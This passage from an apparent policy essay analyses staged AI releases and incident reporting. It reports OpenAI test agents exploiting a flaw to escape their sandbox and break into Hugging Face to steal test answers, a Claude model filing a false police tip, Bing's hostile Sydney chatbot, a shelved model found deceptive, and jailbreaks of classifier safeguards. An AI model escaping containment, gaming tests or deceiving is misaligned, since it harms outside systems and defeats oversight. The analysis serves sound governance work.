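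The Australian government had little say before the breach but gained quite a lot afterwards. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The government also set up a taskforce, and the breach gave it another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. If an agent broke into a small business's website, the owner would not be able to raise it with Altman directly.

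Other countries can't rely on American law to require disclosure of such incidents either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like the activities of OpenAI agents on a German wiki.

A developer that launches in one country could at least accept reports of harm from every country, in the main languages of the places its agents can reach, including from people who have never had an account. This would cost far less than launching in those places. Victims who don't know they have been harmed won't file reports, so the developer would also have to search its own logs for agents that acted on foreign systems.

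### The break-in at Hugging Face

An even more serious break-in happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI (2026) describes a test of how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, broke into its systems using stolen passwords and other unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its database.

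Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), summarising OpenAI's later technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. The activity came mainly from a research prototype, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

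The prototype had not been released in any country, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. Changing the order of countries or the length of the stages therefore could not have prevented the prototype's part in the attack, so q was 1 in the formula.

OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test that its customers' models would have, so the break-in is a poor basis for estimating how often a released model would attack somebody. But a developer has to remove the safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, so it will keep creating this risk before each launch. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

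The break-in did teach OpenAI the kind of lesson a developer is supposed to learn from a first market. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools in ways it hadn't intended, and it delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Testing is in effect a stage before release in the first country, and it needs to be confined to the developer's computers, just as the first release is confined to one country.

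Hugging Face had much better information about the attack than most victims would. It detected the intrusion itself, and its software reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. It thought the attacker might have used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. OpenAI, whose security team had also spotted the activity, publicly named its models five days later.

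An incident can therefore inform a staged release only if somebody notices it and connects it to the product. A hospital in Kenya might recognise an attack by an AI agent, report it to the Kenyan police and never learn that the agent's user was in Canada. The police would then have a record of the incident, but the developer would not have it when deciding whether to release the product in the next country.

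Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to defend itself. It first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. A staged release could cause a similar problem by deliberately withholding a model from some countries. If the developer's newest model is the best tool for investigating attacks, people in those countries have to do without it while users in the first market can already use it to attack them.

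### Which harms staging can reduce

The table sorts the main kinds of harm by where they land and whether they grow with the number of countries served.

| Harm | Where it lands | Does it grow with each country? | Value of staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Mostly on the user and people nearby | Yes | High |
| Dependence on a chatbot | On the user | Yes | High, if the first stage is long enough |
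| Fake images | On anyone whose photo is online | Yes | High if the images are public, lower if they are private |
| Fraud | Wherever the fraudster can reach people | Partly | Moderate to low |
| Cyberattack by a user | On any connected system | Yes for small attacks, hardly for the worst | Low for the worst |
| Break-in by an autonomous agent | On any system the agent can reach | Hardly, if one run is enough | Low, and none if it happens in testing |

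Fraud is the hardest harm to link to a particular country. In December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and claim that those figures had made money from an investment. The Commission's totals cover all the scam advertisements it examined, so they don't show how much AI added.

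A gang that makes such a video needs the AI tool in only one country. It can then buy advertisements in all the others, where Meta's services are already available. But people with less money and reach also commit plenty of fraud, and each country that gets the tool adds more of them. Suppose one large gang would cause half the harm and small-time fraudsters spread evenly over twenty countries would cause the other half, so that h is 0.5 and K is 10. If the gang has a 90 per cent chance of getting the tool in the first stage, and d is only 0.3 because many victims live abroad, staging averts about 16 per cent of the harm.

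Staged release helps more against some cyberattacks than others. If a new model lets thousands of amateurs break into small firms, the damage grows with every country that gets the model, and releasing it in one country first would reveal the problem. But one skilled group can do serious harm by shutting down a hospital network, even if nobody imitates it. A developer that knows only that its model is "good at hacking" can't yet tell whether staging the release would help much.

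Autonomous agents also cause ordinary harm, such as deleting a customer's files or ordering the wrong goods. This harm grows with use and usually falls on the customer, so staging works well for it. Staging fails when the agent acts on other people's systems and a single run can do most of the damage.

### The case for staging everyday harm

Defenders of release by country can reply that most harm from AI is local, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face. For example, a person might rely on bad advice from an AI and suffer for it where she lives.

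Two Australian cases are more typical of this everyday harm. OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) records that the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund in 2025 for a report on welfare compliance. The firm had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the report contained made-up citations. An American company had made the model, but the customer that could demand its money back was the Australian government.

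The same year, personal data about applicants for flood aid in New South Wales ended up in ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, up to 3,000 people may have been affected. The state agency responsible, which had found no evidence that outsiders had accessed the data, told the public and notified the state's privacy commissioner. Here again, the regulator was in the same place as the people at risk.

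If either product had been released first in Australia, a developer following the Australian news would have learned about a fault or a risky use before releasing in the next country, provided it had waited long enough. According to the AI Incident Database, the flood-aid incident happened in March 2025 and was disclosed in October, so even a purely local harm took almost seven months to become public.

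The reply is convincing if we only count incidents. OpenAI's estimates of psychological distress among ChatGPT's users suggest that harms to users could number many thousands a week, far more than the known break-ins by agents. But the reply is weaker if we also consider severity, because one attack that disables hospitals across a continent could outweigh a very large number of false citations. Incident databases can't show by how much, because they don't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and those that draw on news reports also miss most of the small harms.

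The formula can at least show how much this judgement affects the result. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that staging averts 57 per cent of local harm and 6 per cent of harm from a single misuse. It then averts about 52 per cent of a product's total expected harm if 90 per cent of that harm is local, about 32 per cent if half is local, and about 11 per cent if a tenth is local.

Concern about bad medical advice is therefore a good reason to favor releasing a model in one country first. For someone worried mainly about catastrophic attacks, what the developer does before that first release should matter more, such as how securely it isolates its tests and whether its safeguards hold up against skilled attackers.

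## From an incident report to a decision

Even for everyday harm, releasing a model country by country protects later countries only if news of a fault reaches someone who can hold back the next launch. The closest real case is Microsoft's test of a chatbot in India. A user there described the chatbot's hostility in writing about eleven weeks before the wider launch, and Microsoft launched anyway.

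### The path of a report

Suppose a developer has released an AI medical assistant in Canada and plans to release it in Britain next. A pharmacist in Winnipeg notices that the assistant has told a patient to take ten times the right dose, and she fills in the feedback form.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how a large developer would handle her report. OpenAI learns of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press. Staff assess whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams look for the root cause and contain the damage. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires it to report the incident and, if so, reports it by the legal deadline.

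The pharmacist's report therefore has to pass to customer support, then to the safety team, then to engineers who can find the cause, and finally to whoever decides about Britain. If each of these four handovers succeeds nine times in ten, about a third of reports never reach the decision-maker. If each handover takes a week, a report that does get through takes about a month, which in a fast waterfall is long enough for the model to be released in another country.

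A British regulator is outside this chain and hears about the wrong dose only if the developer or a Canadian authority tells them. Responsibility can also be divided by jurisdiction within a company. OpenAI's American company is responsible for its duties under Californian law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited, which has its own board, is responsible for those in the EU. The framework doesn't set out how one learns of an incident that the other handles. It also has no step for delaying a launch in the next country after an incident in one, but OpenAI has had little need for this because it normally launches almost everywhere at once.

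### What happened in India

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Within days the chatbot was insulting people. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he wasn't happily married.

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had met the same hostility months earlier. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen, believe or care.

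Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The Microsoft representative on the forum wasn't sure what the post meant and asked whether it was about Bing. Futurism found another complaint in the same thread, from 5 December. A user knew that Elon Musk had bought Twitter, but the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran the company and accused the user of spreading disinformation.

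Mollman couldn't confirm that the transcripts were genuine, but they closely resemble what journalists saw in February. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) reports that the forum has since gone offline but an archived copy survives.

Microsoft said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It said what it learned there had helped it develop the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

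Bloomberg, however, reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to remove hostile replies that dated back to November. Perhaps the engineers knew about the problem while the people who counted complaints did not. Either way, Microsoft expanded from its test markets to testers in more than 169 countries, and the hostile replies came back.

Once Microsoft looked for a remedy, it found a simple one. Long conversations seemed to confuse the model, so the company capped them, at first at five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes. The cap came about ten days after the launch and twelve weeks after Gupta's post. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may well be true, but Microsoft had also been testing outside the lab, on real users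 in India, for two years.

### Was it GPT-4?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, Roose reported in the *New York Times* an allegation that Microsoft had bypassed the board in India. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team. Later accounts disagree about who confirmed the story and when, but the updated text of Roose (2024) resolves most of the disagreement.

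| When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft | The chatbot tested in India used "earlier models" |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | The new Bing has run on GPT-4 for five weeks |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo | Some OpenAI staff believed the 2022 test in India included GPT-4, and he was told the board hadn't approved it |
| June 2024, before publication | Microsoft | The tests in India used no OpenAI models |
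| June 2024, after publication | Microsoft | A small test did include an early version of GPT-4, and the board reviewed it only afterwards |

Microsoft therefore confirmed both parts of the allegation in June 2024. The correction hasn't reached every reader, since the NZ Herald carried the article as first published, with only the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the confirmation almost two years too late, placing it after a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026.

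According to Madhyamam's summary, the *New Yorker* investigation added that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. OpenAI's directors seem to have heard about it by accident. Windows Central, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman had attended. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, which gives the episode as one reason the directors lost trust in Altman before they fired him in November 2023.

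None of this proves that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft attributed Sydney to earlier models, and said the GPT-4 test was small and mixed the new model's results with others.

Detection worked in India, where a user noticed the fault and described it accurately to the company on a public page. The report went no further than a representative who didn't know what Sydney was. Other reports seem to have gone further. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, but then did nothing to stop a broader rollout. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

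If Kokotajlo is right, better reporting by users would have changed little. But his account is partly second-hand, and Roose doesn't say when the board found out. It may have been after the February launch, in which case the board could not have stopped that launch, though it still failed to stop the later expansion.

### Two months inside a developer

An incident report can be slow even when it stays within one company. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites while the company was testing it or using it internally. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

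The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam. But Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was both the developer and the user, so it didn't have to go through a foreign support desk or rely on a customer who might be too embarrassed to complain. OpenAI took nearly as long to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

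Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported the problem sooner. A false tip from an AI model looks like a false tip from a person, so the police had no reason to contact the company. The only evidence linking the message to the model was in Anthropic's logs, so someone had to read them to find the link.

A two-month delay would use up most of the three months between launches in the twenty-country waterfall. With monthly launches, the developer would have launched in two more countries before it knew about the fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic also failed at first to notice when AI systems tried to break out of their test environments. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, blamed the speed at which the companies work. If she is right, the delay will be longest during a fast rollout, when more countries open before the developer learns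 of a fault.

### What developers have to report

The table lists the main reporting rules as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its voluntary framework in 2025.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
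| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an office for the purpose in its Department of Financial Services |
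| OECD common reporting framework | Any AI incident, and hazards that could lead to one | None | Nobody in particular |

The European rules cover the most incidents. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's own reporting duty still applies to it.

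California's SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If the patient in Winnipeg had lived in Los Angeles and died of the overdose, the developer would probably have had nothing to report under the law.

Gupta's complaint wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three laws, because being insulted by a chatbot isn't serious harm. The false tip in Philadelphia probably wouldn't have been either, but both were valuable warnings. Laws that base reporting on the severity of harm miss mild incidents that expose a fault before it causes worse harm, and a first market is supposed to supply such incidents.

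The deadlines also start late. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the European code's deadline period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. A two-month delay like the one in Philadelphia would therefore pass before the deadline period began. A company that checks its logs less carefully has fewer reports to file and misses no deadlines.

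When a model is released country by country, the largest gap is that regulators in the next country may not receive incident reports from the earlier ones. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, so while a product is available only in Canada, the AI Office can't require a report about it, even if the next release is planned for France. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summary will be anonymous and combine many cases, so it will hardly help a regulator in Brazil who wants to know about one model next month.

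The OECD's framework comes closest to filling this gap. It gives governments 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it, so that officials in Britain could understand a record made in Canada. But it is only a common form, and nobody has to fill it in or send it to anyone.

More simply, governments of countries still waiting for a release can require developers to submit incident records from earlier countries before entry, as drug regulators do when they ask for foreign safety data. A developer seeking approval is already dealing with the government, and is better placed to provide them than a foreign regulator. This is difficult because few countries require permission to launch an AI model.

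A regulator that receives a report may also lack the power to act on it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to a million dollars per violation but gives the state no comparable power to stop a release. Outside the EU, therefore, the person who can delay release in the next country usually works for the developer.

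### A rule for opening the next country

A developer needs to decide before launching in the first country what would stop it from launching in the second. After the first launch, people can argue over any figure, and whether twelve complaints seem like a lot or almost nothing can depend on how much someone wants the second launch to go ahead.

A promise to pause isn't enough on its own. A company submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (which is separate from the OECD's incident framework), apparently from Microsoft, commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. The submission leaves the company to judge what "sufficiently" means, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had broken its promise.

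Suppose instead that the developer of the medical assistant opens five countries with 2 million weekly users each, and that people report a tenth of serious dosage errors. The developer accepts one such error per million user-weeks but wants to stop a product that causes three. It waits six weeks, which gives 60 million user-weeks, and opens the next group only if it has received ten reports or fewer. A less patient developer waits three weeks and allows up to five reports. The table shows the chance that each developer opens the next group, assuming that reports arrive independently.

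| True errors per million user-weeks | Expands after six weeks | Expands after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% |
| 2 | 35% | 45% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |

The impatient developer is four times as likely to let the worst product through, and it is also more likely to hold back the acceptable one. A developer should therefore set a minimum exposure as well as a threshold. The minimum should be in user-weeks, since a developer learns little from six weeks with few users, and there should also be a minimum number of months to allow for slow harms. The developer does not need to reach either minimum before stopping. At the highest rate, the eleventh report would arrive in the fourth week on average, and the developer should stop then.

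Counting incidents toward a threshold makes sense only for errors that the developer can tolerate in small numbers. A single death, or a single break-in at a hospital, should trigger a pause until investigators understand the cause.

The rule has a dangerous weakness because it rewards a developer for collecting fewer reports. If people report only 3 per cent of errors instead of 10, the worst product in the table has a 98 per cent chance of passing after six weeks. Parakhin's "zero negative feedback" would have passed any threshold. The developer therefore has to measure how well its reporting works before it trusts a low count. It could send a hundred invented complaints through the ordinary channels, in each language, and count how many reach the person who decides and how long they take. This test might have revealed that Microsoft's forum staff had never heard of Sydney. To estimate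 how many real errors people don't report, the developer would still need to review conversations or work with local clinics.

One named person should decide whether to release the model in the next country, and the release there should wait until that person signs. What happens if nobody acts matters more than the decision-maker's title. In Kokotajlo's account, the safety board learned about the India tests and did nothing, so the rollout continued. If expansion had required the board's signature, the rollout would have stopped until the board signed.

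Ideally the person would have no stake in the launch. OpenAI has a body that roughly fits, a Safety and Security Committee that belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a duty only to OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. But committees are slow, so this one would do well to appoint someone who can pause a rollout the same day and explain the decision to the committee later.

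The developer also needs a way to withdraw the product from the countries that already have it. That means keeping the previous version ready to run, writing a right to withdraw into contracts with resellers, and rehearsing the switch. Companies can withdraw a model quickly. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* describes how Microsoft removed an open model within hours of publishing it because its researchers had skipped the required safety review. But removing a hosted model from a country where hospitals have begun to rely on it also does harm, so the developer has to plan for what those users will do without it.

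### Would a company keep to it?

The developer sets the threshold, grades and counts the incidents, and earns money from the next launch. It can cheat without openly breaking the rule. For example, it can record a wrong dose as a "quality issue", or declare the minimum exposure reached because a similar model has already run somewhere else. It can also replace the model with a new version and start again with no recorded incidents.

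Companies have cut safety work short when the temptation was weaker. The Sun Journal reports that when OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-4o in 2024, testers squeezed the safety evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. A company would face the same pressure to shorten each six-week wait between groups of countries, and a rival's launch would add to it. Gupta's complaint, a sign that Bing wasn't ready, came at a bad time. It reached Microsoft a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Business Standard, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says Microsoft employees were then worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

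William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told Roose that he hadn't signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world to "see what happens and fix them afterward". His objection also applies to releasing a product country by country, unless fewer people are exposed at the start and the developer stops when the results are bad. Without a rule that binds the company to stop, a faulty product could still be released in other countries after the first.

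Publishing the expansion rule would help hold a company to it. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so including the rule in that document would make it close to a legal duty. The maximum fine of a million dollars per violation is small beside the revenue from one large country, though embarrassment might deter the company more. An outside auditor with access to the incident records would also help, because most of the cheating would happen in how the company counts incidents.

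Still, OpenAI recently called off a planned launch before it had any market data. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

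So a leading developer will sometimes stop a product weeks before launch, even in the middle of a race. I am less confident that it would stop between one country and the next. Before launch, the company has no customers to disappoint or resellers to notify, and the evidence comes from a test that its own safety team ran. After a first stage, it has paying users who mostly like the product, and the evidence against the product is scattered complaints that somebody has to find and add up. OpenAI also had a successor nearly ready. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so shelving the earlier model set it back by weeks rather than a whole generation of products.

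A developer can turn each confirmed incident from the first market into a test that the product has to pass before its release in the next group of countries. Engineers at Microsoft could have replayed Gupta's conversation to the new Bing in an afternoon. If it had threatened them too, the test would have failed in January, before the behavior became a front-page story in February.

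## Releasing by customer or capability instead of by country

A rule for expansion works just as well when the groups aren't countries. A developer can admit vetted customers first, choose users by lot, or withhold some of the model's abilities. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released their most capable models in stages, mainly by customer and ability. This approach is suited to limiting the worst kinds of misuse, which releasing by country hardly reduces. Releasing by country still has advantages for harms that depend on local clinics or laws.

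### Four other ways to stage a release

Under trusted access, the developer first admits organisations or people after checking who they are and what they want the model for, and it can set conditions. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme need hardware-backed passkeys to keep using its most cyber-focused models. Programmes differ a lot in size. According to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a select few companies, while OpenAI opened a security model to thousands of developers.

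In a random rollout, the developer gives the new version to a randomly chosen share of users, for instance 5 per cent of accounts in every country, and raises the share in steps. Everyone else keeps the old version, so the developer can compare the two groups.

The developer can also release the model to everyone but block certain abilities, such as writing code that exploits security holes. It can unblock them later, or only for vetted users.

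Finally, government testers can get the model before any customer does. They measure what it can do and try to break its safeguards.

OpenAI staged a release by capability as early as 2019. It published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, smallest first, because it worried that people would misuse the largest. It published the largest after seeing no strong evidence that anyone had misused the others.

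### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought then that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. It released a public version less than three months later.

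On 9 June Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was available to the general public everywhere Anthropic offers its services. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned a third version for a small number of life scientists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A developer can therefore unlock one dangerous ability for the people who need it without unlocking the others.

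The blocking relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each conversation. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers so broadly that they also catch many harmless requests, and they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. If 5 per cent of sessions triggered a classifier and one session in a thousand involved real misuse, at least 98 per cent of the affected sessions would be harmless. The blocking affects biologists far more than most users, because the older model answers most questions about biology and chemistry.

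Before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon's researchers found the narrower trick that led to the 18-day suspension, so it came to light within three days of launch through their research rather than through an attack.

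Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It can then examine that traffic when an incident happens in a reseller's product.

### The June executive order and the GPT-5.6 preview

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government.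 The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer than a month. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

OpenAI went through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

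| Date in 2026 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| From about late May | The US government, for previews |
| From 3 June | Four private testing organisations as well |
| 26 June | About 20 companies approved by the US government |
| Following week, as planned | More companies, including some outside the United States |
| 7 July | Preview users worldwide, as OpenAI began to widen access |
| 9 July | The general public |

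Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) gives the figure of 20, and The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reports the global expansion on 7 July. The public waited 13 days longer than the first customers. For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners for the previous model.

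Accounts of the approval process differ slightly. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI executives told reporters that the company simply sent the government a list of names and got feedback. The executives couldn't share details of how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

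Little of what OpenAI learned from the 20 companies is public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview was meant to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get work done. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the government's review. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

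The published findings come mostly from testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific ones it was told about, but the institute still expected to find more like them when OpenAI released the model to the public. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search, the model solved 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and none after further fixes.

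Twenty companies could hardly have found a rare fault in 13 days. If each let 1,000 employees use the model, the preview would have covered about 37,000 user-weeks. By the rule of three, no recorded incidents in that much use would rule out only faults that cause more than about one recorded incident per 12,000 user-weeks. Finding the fault in the three-pattern example would take about 800 times as much use.

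OpenAI has another way to look for common faults before they reach users. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had the flagship version of GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each. Software then counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. From this test, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

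Developers can replay past conversations with a new model before release to learn some of what they would learn from a first market, in whatever languages people already use. But replays can't show what a user does after reading the new answer, or how she is doing six months later.

### A random share of users in every country

In the three-pattern example, 5 per cent of the users in all twenty countries is 2 million people, as many as in one country. If a fault is equally common everywhere, a first report becomes fairly certain after 15 weeks whether the developer releases to a random 5 per cent of users or starts a waterfall launch in one country, and both lead to the same number of incidents.

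Suppose the fault occurs only in the language of one country, where it harms 20 people per million user-weeks. If the developer starts a waterfall there, it will very probably get a report within a week. If it starts in any of the other nineteen countries, it will learn nothing about the fault in the first stage, however long it waits. With the random share, the developer doesn't have to guess which country has the fault. The share includes 100,000 people in the affected country, so the developer can expect a report every five weeks and again has a 95 per cent chance of one within 15 weeks.

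Releasing a new version to a random share of users also provides a baseline. Users with and without the new version experience the same school holidays and news, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the product. However, the developer still has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Harm outside the product is harder to compare when a developer releases to a random share of users than when it releases by region. Hospitals record which region a patient lives in but not which version of a chatbot she uses, so a developer that releases by region can compare ordinary hospital statistics between regions, as in a stepped-wedge trial. With a random share, the developer has to ask users about their health or get their permission to link records.

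A lottery also doesn't keep out people who are determined to get in. If the developer draws 5 per cent of accounts, someone who opens 60 of them has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one with access. The Chinese companies that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude would have no trouble doing this. Drawing by payment card or phone number would make getting in more expensive, but not impossible.

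### How the methods compare

| | One country first | Random share everywhere | Vetted customers first | Everyone, with some abilities blocked | Government testers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Many people can get past the border | People can open extra accounts | Partners can share access or lose control of it | Jailbreaks can unlock the abilities | Low, because few people have access |
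| Detection of everyday faults | Depends on number of users | The same | Slow, with few users | Fast | Poor |
| Representativeness | One country | All countries and languages | Mostly experts | All users | Testers imitate users |
| Worst cross-border harm | Hardly reduced | Hardly reduced | Reduced while access stays narrow | Reduced if the blocks hold | Reduced if testers find the danger |
| Fairness | One country takes the early risk | Everyone has the same chance | Favours organisations with good connections | Researchers in blocked fields lose out | One government may get control |
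| Main cost | Lost sales elsewhere | Legal and support work everywhere at once | Lost sales to everyone else | Many false alarms | Delay |

Vetted access works best when a single misuse does all the harm, which is the case where country stages work worst. The share of harm that staging averts is then d(1 − q), where d is the chance of finding the defect in the first stage and q is the chance that the misuse happens during that stage. In the earlier example, d was 0.6 and q was 0.9, so a country stage averted 6 per cent of the harm. If vetting reduced q to 0.1, the share would rise to 54 per cent.

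But honest customers may never reveal what a criminal would do with the model. If d also fell to 0.1, vetted access would avert only 9 per cent, so the developer needs testers to attack the model during this stage. Vetted defenders also help by repairing security holes, which reduces the damage a later attack could do. The formula leaves out this benefit.

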